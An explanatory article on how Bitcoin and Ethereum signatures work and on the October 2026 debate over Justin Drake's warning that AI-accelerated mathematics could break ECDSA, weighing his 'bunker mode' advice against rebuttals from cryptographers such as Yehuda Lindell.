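# Industry rejections of the October 2026 warning that AI could soon break Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures

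## How do Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures work, and what would breaking them mean?

Bitcoin and Ethereum are the two largest cryptocurrencies, forms of digital money that run without a bank. Thousands of independent computers each keep a copy of a public ledger, the blockchain, and add a payment to it only if the payment carries a valid digital signature. The signature is the owner's only claim to the money, and there is no password to reset and no office that can reverse a theft. In October 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that mathematics done with artificial intelligence might soon let strangers forge these signatures. Prominent cryptographers and industry executives rejected the warning. The two sides disagree about the safety of the single mathematical problem behind the signatures.

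### One payment, from key to verification

Suppose Alice owns some bitcoin and wants to pay Bob. Her wallet software has already picked a random 256-bit number, k, as her private key. It then used k to compute her public key, Q, which is a point on an elliptic curve.

Bitcoin and Ethereum use the same curve, secp256k1, whose constants appear in an industry standard, Certicom Research's *Recommended Elliptic Curve Domain Parameters* (2010). Its points are the pairs (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 7, in an arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number slightly smaller than 2²⁵⁶. A fixed rule adds any two points to give another point on the curve. The constants include a starting point, G, that every user shares. Alice's public key is G added to itself k times, or Q = kG. Although k is enormous, her computer finishes this in a fraction of a second, because repeated doubling reduces the work to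 a few hundred additions.

Next the wallet runs Q through a hash function, which turns data into a short fixed-length value that nobody can practically reverse. The result, with a few characters added to catch typing errors, is her Bitcoin address. (An Ethereum address is the last 20 bytes of a hash of the public key.) People can now send her money, and so far the ledger contains only the hash.

To pay Bob, the wallet writes a transaction that names the coins, the amount and Bob's address, and signs it. The usual method is the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, ECDSA. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies it for federal use, and the steps in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) are short enough to follow. The wallet hashes the transaction to get a number e. It picks a second secret number, t, for this one signature only, computes the point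 tG, and takes a number r from that point's x-coordinate. Then it computes

s = (e + rk) / t

in an arithmetic that wraps around at n, the number of points on the curve. The signature is the pair (r, s). (NIST writes d for the private key and k for the one-time number; the letters here follow the formula Q = kG.)

Alice's wallet broadcasts the transaction, the signature and, in Bitcoin, her public key. Every computer that checks the payment first hashes the public key and compares the result with the address. It then computes the point (e/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q is kG, this sum equals ((e + rk)/s)G, which is tG, so its x-coordinate must give r. The check reveals neither k nor t. If someone alters the amount on the way, e changes and the check fails.

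### The problem that protects the private key

Getting from k to Q is easy. The reverse is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem:

Q = kG; find k from Q and G.

Anyone who could quickly compute a private key from a public key on the ledger could sign payments that the computers checking them could not distinguish from the owner's.

The difficulty of the problem is a hardness assumption, meaning that nobody has proved it. For a curve of this size, Certicom Research writes only that solving the problem "is believed to take" about 2¹²⁸ operations. NIST gets the same strength from a rule of thumb, which takes the strength in bits to be half the bit length of n. The belief rests on experience. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, and the best published general method still needs about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer.

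Certicom Research's standard offers two 256-bit curves. The designers generated the constants for one from a random seed, which, according to the standard, makes future special-purpose attacks extremely unlikely. They chose the other, secp256k1, for a structure that makes computation fast. Both have a strength rating of 128 bits, comparable to a 3,072-bit key in the older RSA system.

The number 2¹²⁸ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that performed a billion billion steps every second would need some 11 trillion years to complete that many, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. The fastest supercomputers would take even longer, because they manage roughly a billion billion elementary arithmetic operations a second, and a single step on the curve takes many of those.

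"Break" can mean very different things. Cryptographers would rightly call a method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps a break, but the imaginary machine would still need about 40,000 years to recover one key with it. Drake meant something much stronger. He defined a break as "fast private key recovery", for instance within a week on a large cluster of graphics processors, as Torpey reported in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'* (2026). The imaginary machine completes about 2⁷⁹ steps in a week, so a break in Drake's sense would need a method that cut the work by a factor of more than 500 trillion, and by even more on slower hardware.

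That is a huge factor, but its size is a poor guide to how likely a break is. A single mathematical discovery could close the whole gap, and one that does so for quantum computers, Shor's algorithm, already exists.

### ECDSA, Schnorr signatures and hash functions

Since November 2021, Bitcoin has supported a second signature scheme, Schnorr, which owners can use to spend coins held in a newer format called Taproot. *Schnorr Signatures for secp256k1* (Wuille, Nick and Ruffing, 2020) specifies the scheme. It is a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, one of the public design documents through which developers change the system. The scheme keeps the curve and hash function that Bitcoin already used, and the public key is still the private key times G.

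Schnorr signatures are "provably secure" in the sense that nobody can forge one as long as the discrete logarithm problem is hard and the hash function behaves like an ideal one. The best known proofs for ECDSA need stronger assumptions, so ECDSA could conceivably be broken while Schnorr signatures stayed secure. However, the Schnorr proof gives no protection if either of its assumptions fails. Drake's warning named ECDSA, but a fast way to compute private keys from public keys on secp256k1 would break both schemes, so moving coins to Taproot would not protect them.

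Hash functions involve no curve or private key, and solving the discrete logarithm problem would not reverse them. An address would still hide its public key if that key had never been revealed. Bitcoin mining would also continue. According to the *Bitcoin Developer Reference*, miners compete to add the next block of payments to the ledger by searching for data whose double SHA-256 hash is at or below a target T, which takes 2²⁵⁶/T tries on average. (Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022.) A headline that AI had "broken Bitcoin" could therefore refer to a failure of the signatures that left mining unaffected.

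Breaking the hash function would not reveal Alice's private key, but it could still undermine her signatures. A signature covers the hash of a transaction and not the transaction itself, so if someone could produce two transactions with the same hash, one signature would fit both. NIST therefore caps the strength of ECDSA at the weaker of its two parts, the curve and the hash function.

### When a public key becomes exposed

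An attacker who could solve the discrete logarithm problem would still need a public key, Q, to start from. A public key is exposed if anybody can read it on the blockchain. *Pay-to-Merkle-Root (P2MR)* (Beast, Heilman and Duke, 2024), a draft proposal for a new kind of Bitcoin address, has the clearest inventory of exposed keys in Bitcoin. The table follows its classification and adds ordinary Ethereum accounts for comparison.

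| Where the money sits | Address begins with | When the public key appears on the blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, pay-to-public-key (early coins, including those of Bitcoin's founder) | no standard address | As soon as coins arrive |
| Bitcoin, pay-to-public-key-hash | 1 | When the owner first spends |
| Bitcoin, pay-to-script-hash | 3 | When the owner first spends |
| Bitcoin, the same two designs in the later SegWit format | bc1q | When the owner first spends |
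| Bitcoin, Taproot | bc1p | As soon as coins arrive |
| Ethereum, ordinary account | 0x | When the owner first sends a transaction |

The newest format in use, Taproot, is as exposed as the oldest, and its designers chose this knowingly. *Taproot* (Wuille, Nick and Towns, 2020) puts the public key directly into the output, the ledger's record of coins waiting to be spent, because a hash would have taken up about as much room and everyone checking a payment needs the key in the end anyway. Wuille and colleagues had heard the objection that hashing guards against a break of the elliptic curve, but they judged that protection "very weak at best" because it does not cover a payment waiting for confirmation and a very large part of all bitcoin already lacked it.

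The first of those reasons depends on a distinction Beast and colleagues draw between long-exposure and short-exposure attacks. In a long-exposure attack, the public key has been on the ledger for months or years, and the attacker can take as long as necessary. In a short-exposure attack, the key becomes visible only when the owner broadcasts a payment. The attacker then has to find the private key and push through a rival payment before the network confirms the original, which in Bitcoin typically takes minutes. Drake's example of a break, one week per key, would be fast enough for a long-exposure attack but far too slow for a short-exposure one. Hashing therefore gives more protection against a slow attack than the Taproot designers' phrase suggests, but almost none against a very fast one.

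Public keys can also leak without appearing on the ledger. Many wallets can export an "extended public key", a single string that lets an accountant or a website watch the balances. Anyone who has that string can use software to derive many public keys from it.

Whether a Bitcoin public key is exposed depends as much on the owner's habits as on the address format. A Bitcoin wallet holds money in separate amounts, like banknotes, and spends each one whole. If Alice pays Bob from an amount that is too large, she gets the remainder back as change, which her wallet can send to a new address whose public key is still hidden behind a hash. Her old key is now public, but it controls no coins as long as she doesn't use the old address again. Many people do reuse addresses, and any coins they then hold there have an exposed key.

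Ethereum works more like a bank account. Users receive and send money at one address, which, as Torpey notes, makes it natural to keep reusing it. Anyone can compute the public key from a transaction's signature, even though the transaction does not list the key separately. A single outgoing payment therefore exposes the public key for the entire remaining balance and for any money that arrives later. Users can move to a new address at any time, but this is more of a nuisance than in Bitcoin because their tokens and standing permissions in Ethereum applications are attached to the old one.

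### Theft, quantum computers and new mathematics

People often lose cryptocurrency in ways that don't involve breaking the mathematics behind signatures and that stronger mathematics would not prevent. A thief may copy a private key from an infected laptop, or trick an exchange's employee into approving a payment, which the exchange's own system then signs with a valid signature. Careless software can also expose a key if it fails to make the one-time number t unpredictable. NIST warns that signatures made with too little randomness can reveal the private key, and in 2013 poor random numbers on Android phones exposed the keys of some Bitcoin wallets. NIST also cautions that a device can leak secret material even when the underlying cryptography remains unbroken.

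A quantum computer would attack the mathematics itself. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves the discrete logarithm problem exponentially faster than any known method for ordinary machines. Beast and colleagues estimate that breaking a 256-bit curve this way would take around 100 million operations, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the ordinary method. No quantum computer is yet large and reliable enough to run the algorithm at that size. The industry calls the day one exists Q-day, and Beast and colleagues leave open when or whether it will come. Governments are preparing regardless. NIST plans to disallow elliptic-curve cryptography in US federal systems after 2035 unless it is combined with a post-quantum scheme, one designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

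A classical attack would reach the same result on hardware that people already own. It would require a new idea about the discrete logarithm problem rather than a new machine. This makes it much harder to foresee, because outsiders can follow the progress of quantum hardware from year to year and set deadlines by it, but they have no way to know about an unpublished theorem. Before the dispute, Beast and colleagues had already listed resistance to future mathematical attacks on elliptic curves as a purpose of their proposal, alongside resistance to quantum computers. Some defences apply to both kinds of attack, since both begin with a public key, though a replacement signature scheme would rest on its own hardness assumption. Drake's warning concerned a classical attack, which he thought might come before Q-day.

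## What did Justin Drake warn of, and on what grounds?

Drake posted his warning on the social network X on Wednesday, 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results at once. His post drew millions of views, according to *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026).

Before this warning about AI, Drake was already known for warning about quantum computers. At the Ethereum Foundation he has worked on scaling (getting the network to handle more transactions), consensus (how its computers agree on one ledger) and, more recently, post-quantum security. In January 2026 he announced that the Foundation had formed a Post-Quantum team under Thomas Coratger. In March he co-authored a Google paper on quantum attacks with the cryptographer Dan Boneh and Google's Craig Gidney. According to the crypto media company Bankless, the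 paper cut the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break ECDSA by a factor of about 20, and the estimated time for an attack to nine minutes. Drake put the chance of Q-day by 2032 at 50%, according to Bankless' *Justin Drake Puts Quantum "Q-Day" Odds at 50% by 2032*.

The October warning came with no comparable estimates of what an attack would take.

### A possibility with a worst case attached

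Drake wrote that it was "now reasonable to brace for the possibility that ECDSA breaks before qday". He added that the worst case was a matter of months. He used "breaks" to mean that someone could recover a private key in, for example, a week on a large cluster of graphics processors.

One can accept that sentence without thinking a break likely. Bracing for something is reasonable when

p × L > C,

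where p is the chance that it happens, L the loss that the precaution would avert and C the cost of the precaution. Suppose a company that stores bitcoin for its clients expects a move to fresh addresses to cost 0.1% of its holdings in fees, labour and mistakes, and expects a break to cost it everything. If the move really does protect the coins, it is worth making once the chance of a break exceeds one in a thousand.

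Drake's timing is also looser than it looks. On his own odds for Q-day, "before qday" could easily mean five years, and only the worst case falls within months. By 1 December he was describing a window from 2027 to 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security*. He did not claim that anybody had already broken ECDSA. The Korean journalist 채 (2026) emphasised this in *비트코인·이더리움 서명, 양자컴퓨터보다 AI가 먼저 뚫을 수도…드레이크 ‘벙커 모드’ 촉구*, citing Bitcoin.com News that nobody had demonstrated a practical attack of this kind on ordinary computers.

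Much of this got lost within a day. Wise reported "a prediction that AI will 'break' elliptic curve cryptography within 'months'" and wrote that Drake regarded the breakthrough as essentially inevitable. This presented a possibility as a forecast and treated the worst case as the expected timeline. Drake is partly to blame, since people were always going to repeat "months not years". But the two versions need different rebuttals. A prediction of a break within months needs evidence that one is coming, while advice to prepare for a break is wrong only if the chance is too small, or the precaution too expensive or ineffective, to justify the trouble.

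### What he told people to do

Drake called on the industry to "calmly begin planning" for what he called bunker mode. He said large holders should go first, moving most of their funds to fresh addresses, whose public keys are still hidden behind a hash. He named several companies that could set an example, including the trading platforms Binance, Robinhood and Bitfinex and the digital-currency issuer Tether. He pointed to Project Eleven's "Risk List" as a way to find exposed Bitcoin keys.

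The first payment from a fresh address exposes its key, so moving funds once is not enough. Drake advised holders to send whatever remains to another fresh address each time they sign, ideally within the same block of transactions, according to Wise. The new address can come from the same seed phrase, the list of words from which a wallet derives all its keys, so the owner needs no new backup. 채 reports Drake's view that the precaution requires neither new cryptography nor a new wallet.

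He also told people not to hurry, arguing that a rushed migration would do more harm than good. This is consistent with the inequality above, since haste raises C. It is harder to reconcile with a worst case of months, because a company with thousands of addresses and several layers of approval may need months to migrate without rushing.

Drake expected thieves to start with about 20,000 early addresses that people generally attribute to Bitcoin's pseudonymous founder, Satoshi Nakamoto. Each holds 50 bitcoin, a million in all, and their public keys are exposed. At his example speed of one key a week, a single cluster would need nearly 400 years to get through them. Drake called this protection for small holders "Satoshi's shield". However, some exchange addresses hold far more than 50 bitcoin and would make better targets if their keys were exposed, which is a good reason to start the migration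 with the largest holders. Bitcoin.com News pointed out that the shield doesn't guarantee anyone else's safety.

Bunker mode was meant to be temporary, but Drake could not say when it would end. "Exiting bunker mode safely will require post-AI cryptography," he wrote, meaning signatures that would withstand both AI-driven mathematics and quantum computers. Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum had adopted such a scheme for ordinary payments. Drake promised to push for faster work on Ethereum's scheme.

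### First ground: the pace of AI mathematics

An OpenAI release on 6 October prompted Drake's warning. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company announced "a broad range of new mathematical results" from an internal model it had not yet released. It put the papers in a public repository, many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

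Counts of the release vary. Early press reports, including one in Torpey's outlet Gizmodo, gave 377 results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as settling special cases, and found that 42% had a complete proof in Lean. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

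Drake concluded that mathematical superintelligence had arrived. He wrote that the previous few days had been humbling for human intuition about mathematics, and he gave examples:

- Integer multiplication. Mathematicians widely believed that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least on the order of n log n steps. The model found a way to use fewer.
- The 3SUM conjecture. Given a list of n numbers, do any three add up to zero? The conjecture was that no method could beat roughly n² steps by a fixed power of n, and it turned out to be false.
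- The Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Its unexpected refutation in May was, for Drake, a warning shot.

The first two are better evidence than the third, and than most of the release. Both involved beliefs that no fast method existed, held largely because capable people had looked for one and failed. The security of a private key rests on the same kind of belief, so it matters that two such beliefs were overturned in the same week.

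The new multiplication method saves only a very small fraction of the steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), whereas breaking ECDSA in Drake's sense would require cutting the work by a factor of more than 500 trillion. A mistaken belief about a small gain in efficiency does not show that a belief about a far larger one is also mistaken. The model also produced results on fewer than one in ten of its problems. OpenAI reported no attack on any blockchain's cryptography, as 채 noted, citing the news site CryptoSlate.

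Still, the speed was new. As recently as August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results, which the company thought enough for a separate announcement. Anyone who had estimated the odds of a surprise in number theory before the summer had reason to raise them by October, though the release did not show by how much.

### Second ground: the structure of elliptic curves

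According to the news site Cointelegraph, Drake argued that elliptic curves are in more danger than hash functions because curves have a rich mathematical structure, while hash functions are designed to have as little as possible. Mathematicians can add points on a curve, count them, and map them to other points or to other kinds of number, and the results obey exact laws that have been studied for more than a century. Drake cited Schoof's algorithm (a fast way to count a curve's points), the Frobenius map and pairings as examples of the sophisticated tools that this structure makes possible. A hash function scrambles its input through many rounds of simple operations, and its designers try to leave no pattern for a theorem to describe.

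He also asked, in 채's rendering, whether "our magical 64-byte ECDSA signatures" were too good to be true. The thought behind the question is sound, because the algebraic structure that allows such small signatures is also what a future attack might use. An ECDSA signature is just two 32-byte numbers, and verification works only because multiples of the curve point G add up exactly. Hash-based signatures don't rely on that structure, and the standard versions run to several thousand bytes.

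This structure makes curves a more natural target than hashes for a machine that is good at pure mathematics, but it doesn't make them weak. Mathematicians have examined it for several generations. They knew all the tools Drake listed long before 2026, and designers of curves use one of them, point-counting, to pick safe curves. Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, rejected the comparison, citing the historical record. The argument supports Drake's advice better than it supports his timetable. If either the curve or the hash has to fail, it is better to depend on the hash, as a fresh address does.

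### Third ground: the missing results

Drake noticed how little cryptography there was in OpenAI's release and in similar ones. If a model can solve open problems across nearly all of mathematics, why would it produce so little on the problems that protect money and secrets? He suspected that it had produced more and that the US government had seen to it that nobody published the rest. "Backroom interventionism is my base case," he wrote, and he said he had witnessed the government "censoring academic quantum cryptanalysis results" at first hand. (Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and signatures.)

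A co-author of a prominent paper on quantum attacks is well placed to have seen such a thing, so his testimony deserves some weight, but the inference from it is weaker. OpenAI published nothing on about 3,600 of the problems it had posed, and cryptographic ones may be among those the model failed to solve. Its staff may also have posed few of them. Or the company may have found something and withheld it on its own initiative, as security researchers routinely do until the people affected can repair their systems. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders had little to go on. OpenAI did publish some cryptographic work, since one of its ten August results concerned lattice cryptography, a family of post-quantum schemes. A censor might let harmless results through, but if the theory allows for that, it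 fits almost any pattern of publication.

In December, reports emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic both held unpublished cryptographic findings (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*), so the public record was incomplete at least by then, as Drake had suspected. The reports do not establish that either company had those findings on 7 October, or that the government caused the gap he had noticed.

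### Who took him seriously

Meltem Demirors, a general partner at the investment firm Crucible, thanked Drake for a measured announcement and asked what it meant for hardware wallets and for storage that requires several signatures. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied the same day that people should take "the risks to cryptography from AI-accelerated math seriously" and reduce their exposure to any cryptography that AI might weaken. But he did not recommend that anyone "scramble to move their funds to new wallets today".

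Buterin said that he had lost more money through botched transfers than through all the hacks he had suffered, and CryptoSlate took him to regard such mistakes as the more immediate danger. He still thought it good practice to keep money at an address that had never made a transaction, if the owner could do so easily. He and Drake both opposed a rush and favoured such addresses, but Buterin was less keen on an organised mass migration.

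Buterin went further than Drake on the mathematics. Most people in the field had assumed that elliptic curves would eventually be broken and that hashes and lattices would stay secure. Buterin saw a considerable chance that two more years of AI mathematics would seriously weaken the concrete security of lattices, meaning the work a real attack takes at the key sizes in use. According to CryptoSlate, he included ML-DSA, the lattice-based signature scheme that NIST standardised in 2024. If he is right, a blockchain that replaced ECDSA with ML-DSA might have to replace its signatures again soon after.

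Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, raised the possibility of a still larger loss, without giving a date: "we might lose public key cryptography". That would affect the methods two strangers use to agree on a secret over the internet, as well as signatures on a ledger. Green had sounded more optimistic in July, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Green argued that there had never been a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, and that in the best case cryptographers would gain real confidence in the problems that survived. He made an exception for the case in which AI undermined all the hard problems, or in which "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt".

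Minicrypt is one of five hypothetical worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. In it, public-key encryption is impossible, but one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, still exist. Digital signatures would still be possible because cryptographers can build them from one-way functions alone, and hash-based signatures are the practical version. A blockchain that had already switched to hash-based signatures could still verify payments, but strangers on the internet would lose their usual way of agreeing on a secret key.

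## Why did Coinbase's head of cryptography call the warning "FUD"?

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the US exchange Coinbase, called the warning "the very definition of FUD". FUD, short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", is the crypto industry's term for alarm spread without evidence. Lindell thought the warning was a "really bad take" and had not meant to reply to Drake, but did so on 8 October because it had spread so widely.

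Lindell's opinion carries weight. His website lists him as a professor on leave from Bar-Ilan University in Israel. He is a fellow of the International Association for Cryptologic Research and, as Torpey notes, won the RSA Conference's 2026 award for mathematics. Before joining Coinbase he ran a company called Unbound Security. The biography published with his talk *The journey from academic research to industry deployment of cryptography* gives his main subject as secure multiparty computation, which lets several computers jointly produce a result, such as a signature, without revealing their secrets to one another. Security proofs in that field usually start by assuming that some problem is hard, so he knows very well what such an assumption claims, but looking for ways to break elliptic curves is a different specialty.

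His employer also has a stake in the answer. Coinbase relies on these signatures to protect its customers' coins. A panic would hurt its business and a real break would hurt it far more, so it isn't obvious which way that stake would bias him.

### The argument

Put in order, the posts that Torpey quoted make an argument like this:

1. There is no evidence that the hardness of elliptic curves, an assumption that has stood for decades, has weakened.
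2. AI models have proved many theorems, but this does not show that problems assumed to be hard are easy.
3. The claim that curves are softer than hash functions is conjecture, and historically hash functions have been broken more often.
4. A general break of public-key cryptography would hit banks and software updates as well as Bitcoin, so raising the prospect without evidence is fear-mongering.
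5. The warning is therefore FUD.

Lindell's conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that nobody should tell people to prepare for a danger before there is evidence that it is coming. Cryptographers do prepare for quantum computers that nobody has built, but they have Shor's algorithm and visible progress in hardware as evidence. Drake had no comparable algorithm or record of progress for a classical attack.

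### No evidence of a break

Other critics asked Drake for the same missing evidence. Rob Hamilton, chief executive of AnchorWatch, a company that stores and insures bitcoin, asked which part of the mathematics was degrading. Hamilton, who is not a cryptographer, didn't call a break impossible, but he wanted to see "meaningful progress on math related to ECDSA" before he would worry. Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at the hardware-wallet maker Trezor, said no credible published research had undermined the mathematics of ECDSA, according to *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026), which cites the news site The Block.

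Adam Back replied with one word, "fud-burger". Back is a cryptographer who invented hashcash, a forerunner of Bitcoin's mining, and runs the Bitcoin technology company Blockstream. His reply contains no argument, and an old rivalry probably influenced it. Back pointed out that he had used the term "bunker-mode" himself in 2019, in a debate about how Bitcoin will pay for its security in the long run. Torpey notes that Drake has often criticised Bitcoin on that subject and preferred Ethereum's approach.

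The critics were right about the facts. Drake had named tools that mathematicians have used on curves for decades, and he reported no recent progress with any of them. But a company deciding whether to move its clients' coins needs to know how likely a break is over the next year or two, and the lack of a known attack doesn't settle that.

Suppose someone knew nothing about elliptic-curve cryptography except that people had been trying to break it since 1985 and had failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, puts the chance of a first success in the next year at

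1 / (N + 2)

after N years of failure. With N = 41 this is 1 in 43, or about 2.3%. On this rule alone, a company that ought to move its coins at any chance above one in a thousand, like the one in the earlier example, would need a record of 998 quiet years before it could safely stay put.

The rule is much too crude to serve as an estimate, because it leaves out much of what cryptographers know. The computer scientist Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that any method which only adds points, and ignores how they are written down, needs about √n steps, where n is the number of points. For Bitcoin's curve that is 2¹²⁸. A faster method has to exploit some special feature of the curve, and decades of published research have found none in well-chosen curves that would help much. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, judged that the analysis of several standard systems "appears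 to have stabilized sufficiently" to support the conjecture of 2¹²⁸ security. One of those systems was P-256, a US government curve of the same size as Bitcoin's.

This is stronger evidence against a break than the mere fact that nobody has found one. It should lower the estimate to well below 2.3%, but whether it should go below 0.1% is much harder to say, because assumptions about discrete logarithms have failed before. One version of the problem uses finite fields of small characteristic, which are number systems rather than curves. In 1984 Don Coppersmith found a method for it that later researchers improved only gradually for nearly thirty years. Then in 2013 new results made the problem so much easier that cryptographers had to give up those fields. The results did not carry over to curves like Bitcoin's. Still, in 2012 someone could have said of those fields, too, that decades of work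 had shown no sign of a break.

The calculation also depends on how much effort it takes to prepare, and some of the mockery on this point supports Drake's case. Juan Galt, a pseudonymous reporter at *Bitcoin Magazine*, wrote, "Only an Ethereum developer would think that not reusing addresses is 'Bunker mode'." Wise made a similar point by quoting Satoshi Nakamoto, who in 2008 recommended a new key pair for every transaction, for privacy. If careful Bitcoin users already do this, the precaution takes them almost no extra effort, and even a tiny chance of a break justifies it. The case is harder to make for an exchange with many reused addresses, or for most Ethereum users.

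*Coinbase Lays Out How It Thinks Bitcoin Should Prepare* (Torpey, 2026) reported that on 13 October, five days after Lindell's thread, Coinbase published the features it wanted in a plan to protect Bitcoin from quantum computers, including protection for coins whose keys are already exposed. This doesn't contradict Lindell, who was rejecting a claim about AI. Either kind of attack would target the same exposed keys, so a company can think Drake's warning baseless and still have good reason to do much of what he asked.

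### Hard theorems and hard computations

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a co-host of the podcast *Moonshots*, made the simplest case for worrying in an episode on 15 October. Stone reports him saying that "crypto depends on math being hard" and that AI is starting to make hard mathematics solvable.

Lindell wrote that the inference from "amazing math" to danger for elliptic curves "has no logical basis whatsoever". He was objecting to the confusion of two meanings of "hard". A theorem is hard when nobody can think of a proof, whereas computing a private key is hard because the best known method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, however good the mathematician who follows it. Skill at proofs helps only if a much shorter method exists and that skill is enough to find it.

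Cook (2026), a mathematical consultant, develops the objection in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, pointing out that proving a conjecture most people already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, will not break any encryption. If an attack worked only when the hypothesis was true, an attacker could have run it years ago and seen whether it produced the key. Attackers need a new idea rather than a proof, and Cook thinks that coming up with one takes more creativity than settling a conjecture.

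This is a good reply to much of what OpenAI released on 6 October, but not to all of it. The results on integer multiplication and the 3SUM problem contradicted what most people believed, and the multiplication result was a faster method, which is what an attacker would want. Pure mathematics has also led to an attack before. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a post-quantum scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 for an unrelated purpose. Their attack recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on one ordinary processor core. SIKE relied on a different and much younger problem than ECDSA does, and it gave attackers extra information that a Bitcoin public key does not. The break is therefore weak evidence about Bitcoin's curve, but it shows that a theorem can sometimes lead to an attack without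 much further work.

Hamilton also asked which open problems, apart from the discrete logarithm itself and P versus NP, would break ECDSA if solved. (P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.) He argued that the recent breakthroughs answered defined questions and did not weaken hardness assumptions in general. It's a fair challenge, and Drake had not named any such problem, but there may be few to name. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not make Bitcoin safe, because the discrete logarithm could still be easy to solve. Whether a faster method exists for solving it is also a defined question, of the same kind that the 3SUM result answered.

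Lindell and Drake were partly talking about different quantities. The chance of a break within, say, two years is roughly

p = P(a fast method exists) × P(someone finds it in time, if it exists).

Lindell is right that a pile of proofs in other fields is almost no evidence that a fast method exists, since a computer's skill at geometry doesn't make a curve weaker. But better mathematicians, human or artificial, raise the chance of finding such a method if there is one. Suppose the chance that a fast method exists is 5%, and that AI has raised the chance of finding it within two years from 2% to 20%. Then p, the chance of a break in that time, goes from 0.1% to 1%, even though nobody has learned anything new about elliptic curves. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones, but they show that the inference has some logical basis. They also show how little it supports a break "in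 months", since they still leave a 99% chance that no fast method is found within two years.

The same reasoning makes the record of past failures weaker evidence. People have failed to solve the problem for forty years, so we know how hard it is for them, but we know less about how hard it would be for a new kind of researcher that can attempt thousands of problems at once.

Lindell's description of AI as a prover of theorems was also slightly out of date. In July, Anthropic had published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos, one on the HAWK signature scheme and an improved one on a weakened version of the AES cipher. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes both attacks, neither of which was about elliptic curves.

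### Hash functions and curves

Drake had argued that curves are in more danger than hash functions because they have more structure for mathematicians to work with. Cook broadly agrees. He quotes Ian Cassels, who called cryptography a mixture of mathematics and muddle and warned that "without the muddle the mathematics can be used against you". In Cook's terms, elliptic curves contain a lot of mathematics, while a hash function like SHA-256 is mostly muddle. (He adds that lattices have plenty of structure too, and he sees no reason why they should be immune to new discoveries.)

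Lindell replied, "In fact historically hash functions have been more broken than elliptic curves," and he is right. MD5, which Ron Rivest published in 1992, was once widely used. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions for it, meaning different inputs with the same hash. SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995, lasted until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI made two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Their jumbled designs did not protect either function. Among curves used with the ordinary discrete logarithm, only special families have failed. In the 1990s mathematicians found fast methods for attacking supersingular curves and curves of "trace one". Designers now avoid both with simple tests, which Bitcoin's curve passes.

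However, the attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 found collisions, meaning two inputs with the same hash, which wouldn't reveal a hidden public key. For a good hash function with an n-bit output, finding a collision takes about 2ⁿᐟ² tries, while finding an input that matches a given hash takes about 2ⁿ. An attacker who wants the public key behind a fresh address has to find a matching input. A typical Bitcoin address contains a 160-bit hash, so this would take about 2¹⁶⁰ tries, which is more work than breaking the curve. Even for MD5, the best known attack of this type, from 2009, needs about 2¹²³ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, which is still impractical.

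Bitcoin uses SHA-256, together with RIPEMD-160 for many addresses, and Ethereum derives its addresses with Keccak-256. Neither depends on MD5 or SHA-1. SHA-256 is distantly related to those broken functions, and after Wang's attacks NIST worried enough about it to hold a public competition for an alternative. Keccak, which has a quite different design, won in 2012. SHA-256 has not been broken so far. In 2024 the best practical collision attack reached 31 of its 64 steps. Cook wrote in late November 2026 that few people thought mathematical breakthroughs threatened SHA-256.

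Whether the hash function or the curve is safer hardly matters for Drake's immediate advice. A used address of the common hashed type already depends on the hash function. Moving coins to a fresh address of the same type makes the curve harder to attack without removing any existing protection, so the coins can't become less safe unless the transfer is botched. The ranking matters far more in the longer term, when a blockchain has to choose a replacement for ECDSA and might pick one that relies only on a hash function.

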